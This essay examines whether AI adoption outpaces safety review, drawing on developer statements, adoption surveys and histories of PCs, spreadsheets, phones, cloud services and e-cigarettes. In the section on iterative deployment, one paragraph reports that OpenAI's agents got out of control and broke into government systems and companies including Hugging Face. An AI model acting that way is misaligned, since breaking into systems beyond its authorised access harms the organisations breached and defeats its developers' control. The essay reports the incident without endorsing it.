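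Developers' rivalry is harder to separate from public demand, because developers compete largely for users. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI writes that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice". Rivals threaten OpenAI largely because people can choose them instead.

A small model makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a developer is considering one more week of testing. During that week, n people will choose their first chatbot. Because the developer has nothing new to offer, a share m of them will go to a rival and stay there. Each would have been worth v dollars. Then

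cost of one week's delay = n × m × v

The cost of a week of testing depends on both demand and rivalry. If a million people are choosing a chatbot, 30% of them would go to the rival and each is worth $20, the week costs the developer $6 million. The cost doubles to $12 million if two million people are choosing, or if the rival improves its product enough to attract 60% of the original million. An outsider who sees only that the developer dropped a week of testing cannot tell which of these happened. Without a rival, the developer would lose little by waiting, because most of the million would arrive a week later. If no one were choosing a chatbot, it would lose no one to the rival.

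When a company blames a rival's launch for a short test, claim (b), that expected demand shortens the review, may therefore still be true, because the launch would have mattered less if fewer people had been waiting. But the model omits other things developers compete for. Askell and colleagues mention scarce hardware, data and research talent, which a developer may hurry to secure even when the public has little interest in the product. To separate the effects of demand and competition, researchers need cases in which only one of them changed, such as a very popular AI model with no close competitor. The release decisions of 2026 are worth examining for such cases.

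Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost. These are statements of intent.

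### Early use as part of the review

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse the model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems to learn from their use.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning. The company once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single jump. Developers could only rehearse for that jump, so it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the one before. If so, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The public also gets time to adapt.

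There is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no stake in OpenAI's policy, give other examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had expected people to stop after a few turns. Google had seemingly never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. The sepsis tool also passed its tests but failed on the wards. If nobody can finish a review until people start using the tool, then anyone who says that uptake outruns review misunderstands what a review can do.

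Altman defended the policy again in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had got out of control and broken into government systems and several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Ifeng's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, quotes him as calling the incidents lessons, though the affected organisations had not agreed to take part. It also quotes him as saying that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality.

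Learning from use works only if the developer can limit how many people a fault reaches, if somebody notices the harm, and if the developer can reverse the release. To see why the number of users matters, suppose that a chatbot harms one user in 10,000 each month, that one harmed user in ten complains, and that the developer recognises the pattern after ten complaints. The fault will harm about 100 people before the developer recognises it, however many users there are. With a million users this takes a month, and with 100 million about seven hours. But if the repair then takes half a month, the fault harms another 50 people in the smaller group and 5,000 in the larger. In a trial with only 10,000 users, however, the developer would wait more than eight years for the tenth complaint.

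The example also depends on harmed users knowing what happened to them and telling the developer. People quickly noticed Sydney's outbursts because they could read them on the screen. Nobody can see that a sepsis tool has missed a patient without comparing its alerts with later diagnoses. The comparison is even harder when doctors consult ChatGPT on private accounts. OpenAI may have the conversation but doesn't know what happened to the patient. The hospital does, but it doesn't know about the conversation, so neither can learn much from a mistake.

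A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. Withdrawing a closed model is easier, although it angers people who have come to rely on it. Withdrawal also does not help a client whose contract has already leaked, so iterative deployment is a poor answer to claim (a). OpenAI may learn from an accountant's careless upload, but the accountancy firm still had no chance to decide whether to allow it.

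OpenAI accepts some of these limits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early defence of the policy, it wanted society to work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". In a later account, the company foresees models too risky for ordinary release, which it might test in secure settings, offer only to trusted users, or keep to itself while releasing tools the models developed. Altman writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may at times have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. He adds that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". If a developer releases a new system before people have understood the last one, they learn its lessons too late to improve the new one.

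### Where the four views part

More than one of these views can be true at once. Hospitals can adopt AI slowly while their doctors take it up early, and a company can rush a release because of a rival and still learn a lot from the release. But the views' supporters would give different answers to five questions.

1. **How fast and how deep is uptake?** Those who think that it outruns review point to the share of people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures and ask how often people use it, and for what. If most use is occasional and trivial, a late review usually does little damage, though one upload is enough to expose a contract.

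2. **Does history show a pattern?** Marchant's pacing problem implies that the gap will recur with each fast-moving technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see decades of slow adjustment in the history of electricity. No clerk could bring a dynamo to the office, however, so technologies that individuals could take to work themselves are a closer comparison.

3. **Does use come before approval?** If safety slows diffusion in dangerous work, unapproved use should be rarer in hospitals than in ordinary offices, or largely confined to harmless tasks. If managers and suppliers set the pace, much of what looks like workers' initiative should turn out to have started with them.

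4. **Does demand shorten testing?** If only rivalry matters, developers should test for less time when a competitor is close, however many users they expect. If demand matters too, a product for the general public should get a shorter test than a specialist product whose developer faces equally close competition.

5. **Can developers limit exposure and reverse a release?** OpenAI's argument depends on a yes, at least for its riskier systems. The answer is no if people outside a trial group can easily get the model, if a stage fills with users before anyone has read the first complaints, or if too many people depend on a model for its developer to withdraw it.

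## How fast individuals have taken up AI

Both sides in the dispute over how fast AI is spreading often cite the same paper. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) measured how many Americans use generative AI and compared the result with the early years of the personal computer and the internet. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast cite the paper's count of users, while Narayanan cites its estimate of working hours.

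### The main survey

The three economists added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey copies much of the wording and question order of the US government's main household employment survey, which in October 1984 asked people whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, the economists asked almost the same question: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also asked about use outside work. They counted respondents who had never heard of generative AI, about a quarter of the total, as non-users.

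The economists collected 5,014 responses in August 2024 and 5,329 in November from a commercial panel of about 15 million people. The panel is not a random sample, so the survey company chose whom to invite by age, education, income and other traits, and the economists weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences.

Weighting cannot correct the results if people who join online panels are keener on technology than similar people who do not. As a check, Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a second online panel, where 40.7% used AI, compared with 39.6% in the first. They also found that 29% of their respondents used ChatGPT. A Pew Research Center survey some months earlier found that 27% had ever used it. Pew recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access.

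*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 2026, with higher figures for the same period, late 2024:

| | Working paper, February 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work or elsewhere | 39.6% | 45% |
| Used it for work in the previous week | 22.9% | 27% |
| Used it every workday | 9.0% | 10% |
| Share of all work hours assisted by AI | 1–5% | 1–7% |
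| Spread at work, compared with the PC | as fast | faster |

The conclusion in the last row changed after the percentages did. In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues gave the higher percentages but still wrote that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC.

To compare technologies of different ages, the economists counted years from each one's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. In the working paper, 27% of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, and 25% used a computer after three. The difference was much larger outside work, at 34% for AI and 5% for computers. The internet figures, which combine work and home use, were about 20% of Americans in the second year and 60% in the seventh.

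### Growth since 2024

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Adoption Monitor, which tracks several surveys, estimates that 62% of Americans used AI in May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives a matching figure of 61.8% for people aged 18 to 64 in the second quarter of the year. Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots* gives a lower figure of 49% for chatbot use alone among adults of all ages. Nearly 90% of the users in the Monitor's data use AI every week, but a quarter use it daily, which is only about 15% of the working-age population.

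The share of employed adults who use AI at work rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The series also allows a fairer comparison with the PC, at the same point after release. Three years after ChatGPT came out, 41% of workers used AI, compared with the 25% who used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out.

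Other surveys disagree about how common AI use at work is, and even about whether it is rising. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their jobs, and 13% did so daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The Monitor notes that work use is still rising in Gallup's figures and those of Bick and colleagues, but falling in a third survey, by Hartley and colleagues. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* surveyed 1,163 adults in June 2025 from a panel recruited mainly by address. Among those with jobs, 27% to 29% used generative AI for work, compared with 35% or slightly more in the series by Bick and colleagues at the time. The Brookings sample is small, but the difference suggests that online panels may overstate work use by several percentage points.

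Uptake has also been much slower in some countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans, whose national shares ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The American share had risen by 3.6 percentage points since the previous summer, compared with about one point at most in Germany, France and Italy.

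Ease of access cannot explain this gap, because ChatGPT is about as easy to open in Milan as in Chicago. Bick and colleagues calculate that differences in the workforce and in the mix of firms account for 55% of it. When they also include whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they can account statistically for nearly all of it. This fits the argument that managers set much of the pace of adoption, although some managers may have encouraged AI only after their staff started using it.

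The earlier hospital example assumed that the odds of use double every one to six months. The national odds now double far more slowly. The odds that a working-age American used AI for any purpose doubled from 0.81 to 1.62 in the 21 months between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The odds of using it at work rose by about two thirds. At that workplace rate, if 45% of a firm's staff use AI when a review begins, about 51% will use it after nine months and 47% after three. Most of the users the reviewers are worried about started before the review, so a quicker decision would make little difference to their number.

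A new product can still spread quickly at first. ChatGPT reached 100 million users worldwide within about two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It had about 350 million users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, 20 million of whom paid. Paying users more than tripled between January 2024 and April 2025, but total users grew faster, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%.

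### Starting dates, prices and hardware

The ranking of AI and the PC depends partly on the start date chosen for the PC. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units, and they disclose that they based their dates partly on ChatGPT's answers. With a 1977 start, the computer took seven years to reach 25% of workers, and AI's lead becomes much larger.

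AI's starting date is just as debatable. Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2020. Three years later, in mid-2023, Gallup found that 21% of employees used AI, slightly below the 25% for computers three years after their starting date. Counted this way, AI would have no lead over computers at work, at least for the early years. But GPT-3 was a product for programmers, and ChatGPT is the closer equivalent of a computer that an office manager could order from a catalogue. The published dates are reasonable, but they do not support distinctions as fine as that between "as fast as" and "faster than".

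Price matters more. In the early 1980s a household had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC, and in the 1990s it needed a modem and a subscription to get online. ChatGPT was free, and by 2022 nearly 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. AI and the PC differ most in use outside work, where people would have had to pay for the computer themselves. At work, where the employer usually paid, the working paper's rates of use for the two technologies were almost equal. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar rates of use at work need not mean similar benefits.

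The same problem affects comparisons over a longer period. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Both required running a wire to each house. AI uses the wires, phones and laptops that people already have, so comparing it with other internet services is fairer. Epoch AI also makes that comparison and finds that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than Instagram or Spotify, though the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may be exceptions.

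Because AI is cheap, an economist who uses the speed of its uptake to estimate its value should give that speed less weight. Safety reviewers have no reason to make this adjustment, since a contract that an employee uploads through a free account has still left the firm.

### Light use and heavy use

*Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Narayanan called the first version of the working paper a "hype case study". He objected that its 40% figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month, whereas people who spent thousands of dollars on an early PC did not use it just once a month. That version estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, which Narayanan considered a "glacial pace" compared with what AI's promoters had predicted.

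In the February 2025 version, 39.6% of working-age Americans used AI, and 32% had used it in the previous week. But much of the weekly use was light. Among people who used AI in the previous week but not every day, about 45% used it on only one day. A fifth of workers who used AI spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it.

His comparison with early computers is harder to answer. The government's 1984 question allowed only a yes or a no, and Bick and colleagues wrote their questions about days and minutes of use specifically for AI, so they have no equivalent figures for the PC. Secretaries were among the heaviest early users of computers. A secretary who typed on one all day in 1984 and a manager who asks a chatbot to improve a headline once a week would both answer yes. Because the two surveys used the same wording, light users count in both years, but there may have been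 more of them in one year than in the other.

Newer data suggest that AI use at work has grown mainly because more workers use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 39%. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users and non-users work similar hours, the AI-assisted share of a weekly user's hours rose from about 14.5% to 16%, an increase of only about a tenth.

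Use is also limited within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but use exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of that work involves care or safety, and the economists suggest that liability may discourage AI use. This would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

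Epoch AI, however, estimates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown up to twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024. The estimate rests on one remark by Altman, and longer answers from the models could explain part of the increase. Still, the estimate points to a weakness in measuring use by hours. If a worker spends five minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone all afternoon, a survey about the worker's time may record only the five minutes.

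### Why surveys of firms give lower figures

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while 41% of workers said they used it for their jobs. In a third survey, of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. Allen (2026) compares the three figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. The gap between the first two figures therefore does not necessarily mean that employees have gone ahead without their employers.

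In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 410 employees, has officially adopted AI, and half its staff use it. So 10% of the town's firms have adopted AI, 82% of its workers work for one that has, and 41% of all workers use it. These numbers resemble the American ones, even though nobody in the town uses AI without permission. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have only about 27% of the jobs. Large firms have most of the jobs and are also the most likely to use AI.

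The Census Bureau's wording lowered its figure further. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which could exclude a marketing department that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT. When the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) concludes that the gap between workers and firms was "mostly illusory". European firms, which choose from a list of specific AI technologies, report more use. The paper projects from the European pattern that 34% of American firms would report using AI for some purpose, twice what the revised question found, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

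Some of that remainder could be use that employers don't know about. Allen doubts that such use is still a major cause, because executives report so much adoption. John Haltiwanger, an economist at the University of Maryland who advises the Census Bureau, describes a more direct test in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The bureau asked firms how their workers used AI even where it was not part of the firm's formal processes, and the gap was smaller than he had expected. But managers can report only the use they have noticed, so the gap between the two kinds of survey is a poor measure of unapproved use. Researchers have to ask workers about that directly. The gap is also a poor test of claim (a), that uptake precedes the institution's review, because a firm can adopt one AI tool without having examined the others its staff use.

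### Exposure comes before dependence

At average American rates, about 450 employees in a firm of 1,000 use AI for work, 390 in a given week and perhaps 120 or 130 every day. AI assists about 6% of the firm's working hours, which equals the hours of 63 full-time employees.

The risk of a leak depends mainly on the 450, because a single upload can cause one and somebody who uses AI twice a year may know less than a daily user about what is safe to enter. This risk reached much of the workforce within three years of ChatGPT's release. Reviewers starting a nine-month review at the release would have had to settle the rules on confidential data near the start to get ahead of the risk.

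Reliance on AI's mistaken answers grows more slowly, mostly among daily users, which gives employers more time to compare AI's answers with the results. It can also grow when the number of users does not. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that workers learn the tool where its benefit is obvious and then try it elsewhere. An employer that counts only accounts would miss this growth.

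Hours of use are also an imperfect measure of how much people depend on AI. A doctor who takes one minute to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and changes a prescription because of the answer, adds almost nothing to the share of work hours assisted by AI.

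## What happened with personal computers, employees' phones and cloud services

Office workers started using personal computers, their own phones and cloud services at work before their employers had rules for them. Unlike electricity, each of these could enter an office through one person or department. Employers eventually accepted all three, but the time they took to control each one varied widely.

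### Personal computers and spreadsheets

In the 1970s a company's computing department ran its large central computer and wrote its programs, and other departments waited their turn. "End-user computing" began when people outside that department started writing or commissioning programs for themselves. Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, studied it at seven companies and described one in detail, a large manufacturer they called APEX. Its staff used the central computer through terminals on their desks. In about a decade, this use grew from nothing to account for a quarter of the cost of running APEX's computers.

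The users' main reason was probably delay. One programmer said the computing department would take at least eight months to start work on a request, and the user's needs would probably have changed before the program was ready. APEX had standards for documenting critical programs, but it let users decide which programs were critical, and they rarely chose their own. One employee had built, but not documented, the model that set regional sales targets, on which sales staff's bonuses depended. APEX had approved the computer and the programming language, but nobody had reviewed what people built with them. This is an example of claim (c), that use spreads beyond what a review covered.

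Rockart and Flannery expected end-user computing to go through the same stages as earlier corporate computing. A company tries a technology, its use spreads too fast, managers impose controls, and the technology becomes routine. They worried most about the controls, because managers who had lost control of earlier computing projects had cancelled much worthwhile work along with the bad.

With a personal computer, a department no longer needed the central machine. Benson (1983), in *A Field Study of End User Computing*, interviewed 67 users and 19 computing professionals in St. Louis between December 1982 and March 1983. Computing departments were still trying to develop policies more than a year after the IBM PC went on sale.

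Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found much the same in the federal government. GAO's *Small Computers in the Federal Government* (1983) reported that use had "advanced much faster than agencies' efforts to manage these resources" and that some agencies did not know how many small computers they owned. Ray Kline, then acting head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, wrote in *Managed Innovation* that federal employees "aren't waiting for guidance" and were bringing in their own machines.

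A GSA working group considered a moratorium on buying computers and rejected it. In June 1983, 22 months after the IBM PC's release, it recommended letting employees continue to use them, with training, technical support and some controls. GSA then invited its 30,000 employees to propose uses for personal computers. Each justification could be at most one page. Two people reviewed the more than 100 proposals and approved about half. Applicants had to estimate the gain in productivity, so the review was more a test of value than of safety.

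Most of the damage GAO described in 1983 was waste. One agency was buying about $7 million worth of minicomputers while using only about 15% of the capacity of the 20 or so it already had. GAO also warned that nobody was checking the data on small computers, even where agencies used it for financial decisions. Later research on spreadsheets supports that warning.

*Considering Functional Spreadsheet Operator Usage Suggests the Value of Example Driven Modelling* (2008) describes the first study of spreadsheet errors, from 1987. Nine experienced users built spreadsheets for researchers at IBM, and 44% of those spreadsheets contained errors. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them, according to Panko and Ordway's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008).

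Such high figures are possible even when people rarely make mistakes. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the formula. If each of n different formulas has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one with 300 has a 95% chance.

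Many of these errors do no harm. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and confirmed each error with the person who had built the file. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The others had 117, of which 47 changed no result, but the largest changed one by over $100 million. Campbell (2008) describes a Canadian power company that lost $24 million in 2003 after a cut-and-paste error led it to misprice a bid.

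Powell and colleagues had the impression that people took no more care when mistakes would matter more. One of the best spreadsheets was a staff rota for a medical practice, where a mistake would have mattered little. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and prone to error. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will be more cautious where mistakes are more serious, although the sample was small, with 25 spreadsheets from volunteers.

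Few employers had any policy on spreadsheets until 2002, 23 years after VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale. That year, an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives assess the controls on their company's financial reporting. This "finally forced" companies to examine their spreadsheets, Panko and Ordway write. In 2005, three years after the act, Panko polled about 800 finance professionals, and 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reports. Only 16% said their firm tested nearly all of these spreadsheets, and most of those who reported any testing meant that someone looked the file over.

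Panko and Ordway explain the neglect as a vicious cycle. A firm that doesn't test its spreadsheets finds few errors, so it sees no need to test. Some of the Australian managers who played down unapproved AI use similarly kept few records that could have revealed a problem. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, still found companies highly overconfident about their spreadsheets' accuracy. Employers accepted the personal computer within a few years and gradually learned to manage it, but they never gained comparable control over what their staff calculated on it.

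### Employees' own phones

"Bring your own device" means that employees use their own phones, tablets or laptops for work. When Apple's iPhone went on sale in June 2007, many employers already issued BlackBerry phones, which their technical staff could manage centrally. The iPhone lacked equivalent controls, but some people used it for work anyway.

In March 2008, Apple (2008) announced software that would let an employer enforce password rules and erase a lost iPhone remotely. In *Apple will build Microsoft exchange into every iPhone*, Fortune's Elmer-DeWitt (2008) called the update "everything on your IT department's wishlist". Nike's head of technology said in Apple's press release that employees were already using iPhones, and Disney reported hundreds of users. Apple chose these companies to endorse its product, so they may not be typical.

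Apple added safeguards quickly because it wanted to sell iPhones to businesses, which could refuse to connect them to their email. Demand therefore gave Apple a reason to make the phone safer, whereas under claim (b), expected demand shortens a review. Both effects can exist, since Apple launched the phone first and added these safeguards afterwards.

Official guidance took longer. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first guidelines on mobile devices in November 2008. The Federal CIO Council's *Bring Your Own Device* (2012) gave agencies voluntary advice and examples. *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), which revised the NIST guidelines, expressly covers phones that employees own. *Mobile Device Security* (Boeckl, Grayson and colleagues, 2023), NIST's practice guide devoted to employee-owned phones, came out 16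 years after the iPhone.

The main control is device-management software, which employees agree to install on their phones. The employer can then require a password, restrict which apps may run and erase work data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, used it in a 2012 trial. The agency had been spending $800,000 a year on BlackBerrys, and after a budget cut it encouraged employees to use their own phones instead. Its chief information officer first spent months agreeing rules with security staff, lawyers and the employees' union. This programme is a counterexample to claim (a), because managers started it and the review came before employees used their phones under it.

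The Treasury's Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau kept its data off personal devices. The bureau's own computers ran the programs and stored the files, and an employee's tablet or laptop only displayed the screen. The bureau did not have to review each new device, because a lost one would contain none of its data. By August 2012, about 70% of its staff worked through this system, some on their own devices.

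It is hard to say how much harm employees' phones did before these controls arrived. Souppaya and Scarfone discuss threats such as theft, untrusted apps and insecure networks, but their list doesn't show how often any of them caused a loss. Researchers audited spreadsheets and counted the errors, but no equally direct evidence exists for the early years of employees' phones.

Employers also incorporated this technology. Harris, Ives and Junglas (2012), in *IT Consumerization*, examine how organisations try to limit the risks of consumer devices and apps while gaining the business benefits. Gregory et al. (2018), in *IT Consumerization and the Transformation of IT Governance*, treat employees' consumer habits as a cause of change in how companies govern technology.

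### Cloud services

A cloud service lets a customer rent storage, computing power or software over the internet. Amazon opened its storage service in March 2006, and anyone with a payment card could use it. A team that would once have asked the technical department for a server could rent one the same day and claim the cost as an expense. Technology that staff use without the department's approval became known as shadow IT, and the term "shadow AI" comes from that name.

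IT departments often did not know how many cloud services their staff used. In 2015 the network company Cisco reported that these departments typically estimated 51 services, while network traffic showed 730. Cisco sold a service for finding such use, so it had a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Such a count also gives equal weight to a website someone used once to convert a file and a service that holds the company's payroll.

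In May 2010, GAO's *Information Security* assessed the federal government's guidance on using cloud services securely. The government set up its approval programme, FedRAMP, the following year. Under FedRAMP, a provider goes through a standard security assessment and agencies can reuse the results, so an approval takes much less work for the second agency than for the first.

The US government requires agencies to use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services, but GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always do so. One agency had 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 had 157 between them. The number of authorisations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports a further rise of about 60% by April 2023, when nine agencies were still using unauthorised services. Agencies may have reviewed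 some of these services in other ways, but the figures show that use outside an official process can continue for years, even in organisations that have to follow it.

Companies also bought cloud access security brokers, programs that monitor the traffic between employees and cloud services. A broker can list the services in use, block some of them and stop staff from uploading sensitive files. It generally doesn't catch people who switch to their own phones, and neither does a ban on chatbots.

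Neither Cisco's count nor GAO's measures harm. The government now wants more use of the cloud. In a newer review, GAO describes agencies as "faced with the need to accelerate their adoption of cloud services" while keeping their systems secure.

### E-cigarettes and prescription drugs

As with office technology, people used e-cigarettes before an official review. These devices, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, reached the American market around 2007. The FDA tried to stop imports of them as unapproved drug products, but in December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that it had to regulate them as tobacco products unless the seller claimed a medical benefit. The FDA did not issue the rule extending its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes until May 2016.

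Teenagers took up e-cigarettes in the meantime. The federal National Youth Tobacco Survey found that the share of high-school students who had used one in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015. On those figures, the odds of use doubled about every 13 months. Use grew more slowly than in most of the earlier hospital examples, but the review lasted years instead of months.

After the 2016 rule, the FDA let companies keep selling existing products while they prepared their applications, and it postponed the deadline until a court ordered an earlier one. E-cigarette use among high-school students peaked at 27.5% in 2019, and the FDA did not authorise any e-cigarette until October 2021. By 2024 use had fallen to 7.8%, although companies were still selling many unauthorised products. The fall can't all be attributed to the review, because Congress had raised the minimum age for buying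 tobacco to 21 and the pandemic had closed schools.

In 2019 and early 2020, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping put about 2,800 Americans in hospital and killed 68 people. Investigators traced most cases to an additive in cannabis products, not to ordinary nicotine e-cigarettes. There is better evidence that the late review led to addiction among teenagers. But trials have also found that e-cigarettes help some adult smokers to quit.

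The law keeps a new prescription drug off the market until a review is complete. Since 1938 American companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to prove that it works. Patients ordinarily cannot buy the drug from a pharmacy before then, however much they want it. If the court in the e-cigarette case had accepted the FDA's argument, companies would have needed approval before selling e-cigarettes too. People were able to use e-cigarettes before they were reviewed more because of the law than because uptake was fast.

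Some drug use escapes review even in a closed market. Around 1960, an American company gave doctors the sedative thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for what it called a trial. About 20,000 people received it, although the FDA had not approved it for sale. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA did not consider, which is another instance of claim (c).

### How long control took

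The table gives the time between each technology's arrival and an important step towards controlling it.

| Technology | Reached users | Step towards control | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers in US agencies | IBM PC, August 1981 | GSA's recommendations, June 1983 | 1 year 10 months |
| Spreadsheets in company accounts | VisiCalc, 1979 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 23 years |
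| Employees' smartphones | iPhone, June 2007 | Apple announces employer controls, March 2008 | about 8 months |
| Employees' smartphones | iPhone, June 2007 | Federal advice on personal devices, August 2012 | 5 years 2 months |
| Cloud services in US agencies | Amazon's storage service, March 2006 | FedRAMP, 2011 | over 5 years |
| E-cigarettes | About 2007 | FDA rule, May 2016 | about 9 years |
| E-cigarettes | About 2007 | First FDA authorisation, October 2021 | about 14 years |
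| New prescription drugs | After approval | FDA approval | none, for ordinary sales |

The steps in the table are different kinds of action, so the table doesn't rank the technologies by danger or the institutions by speed. Sarbanes-Oxley was a law about financial reporting, and Apple's announcement was about a product feature. An individual company could have banned iPhones or written a spreadsheet policy long before the dates shown. The starting dates are also debatable, especially for employees' phones, since people used other mobile devices for work before 2007.

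Two of the technologies appear twice because a rule is different from an effective control. A regulator can issue a rule years before it reviews any product, but with the iPhone, the technical control came before the federal advice on personal devices.

### A biased sample

Personal computers, phones and cloud services present the same selection problem as the Samsung and Eindhoven leaks. These technologies are familiar because they spread, and nobody had much reason to write about a tool that staff tried once and dropped. A list of famous cases will therefore exaggerate how often use outruns review.

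Selective memory can greatly exaggerate how often use outruns review. Suppose employers encounter 100 new tools. Ten spread before a review, and the other 90 either pass a review first or never catch on. If people later remember nine of the ten but only one of the 90, use will have outrun review in 90% of the cases they remember but only 10% of all cases.

Reports of harm have the same bias. Campbell mentions a collection of 89 news stories about substantial spreadsheet errors, going back to 1995, and adds that "minor mistakes don't show up in newspapers". Audits are better evidence because they also count files without errors. But *Correctness is not enough* points out that auditors may have picked spreadsheets they already suspected, which would raise the error rate, or important ones that people had already checked, which would lower it.

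The workplace histories also contain counterexamples. When GSA asked the business executives on its advisory board about personal computers, roughly half said their companies had tight controls, and some of the others wished they could start again with more control. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote its rules before its trial of personal phones. One small consulting company in the study by Powell and colleagues had no errors in its five spreadsheets. These examples don't provide a rate either, but they show that organisations facing the same technology at the same time behaved differently.

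To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list the tools that employees could have adopted in a given period, including those that failed, and find out which came into use before a review. The histories here cannot replace such a list, but they are better evidence of what institutions do once employees are already using a tool that hasn't been reviewed.

### What carries over to AI

Phones and cloud services mainly put data at risk, and employers managed that risk by controlling where the data could go. Employers can use some of the same methods with chatbots, such as approving one supplier, setting terms for how it stores files and blocking uploads to others. A shared approval system like FedRAMP could also save each hospital or agency from repeating the same security checks.

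The Treasury bureau's solution is harder to apply to chatbots. An employee's tablet could display a document without storing it, but a chatbot has to receive the text of a contract to summarise it. The employer must either trust the chatbot's supplier with the contract or run a model on its own computers.

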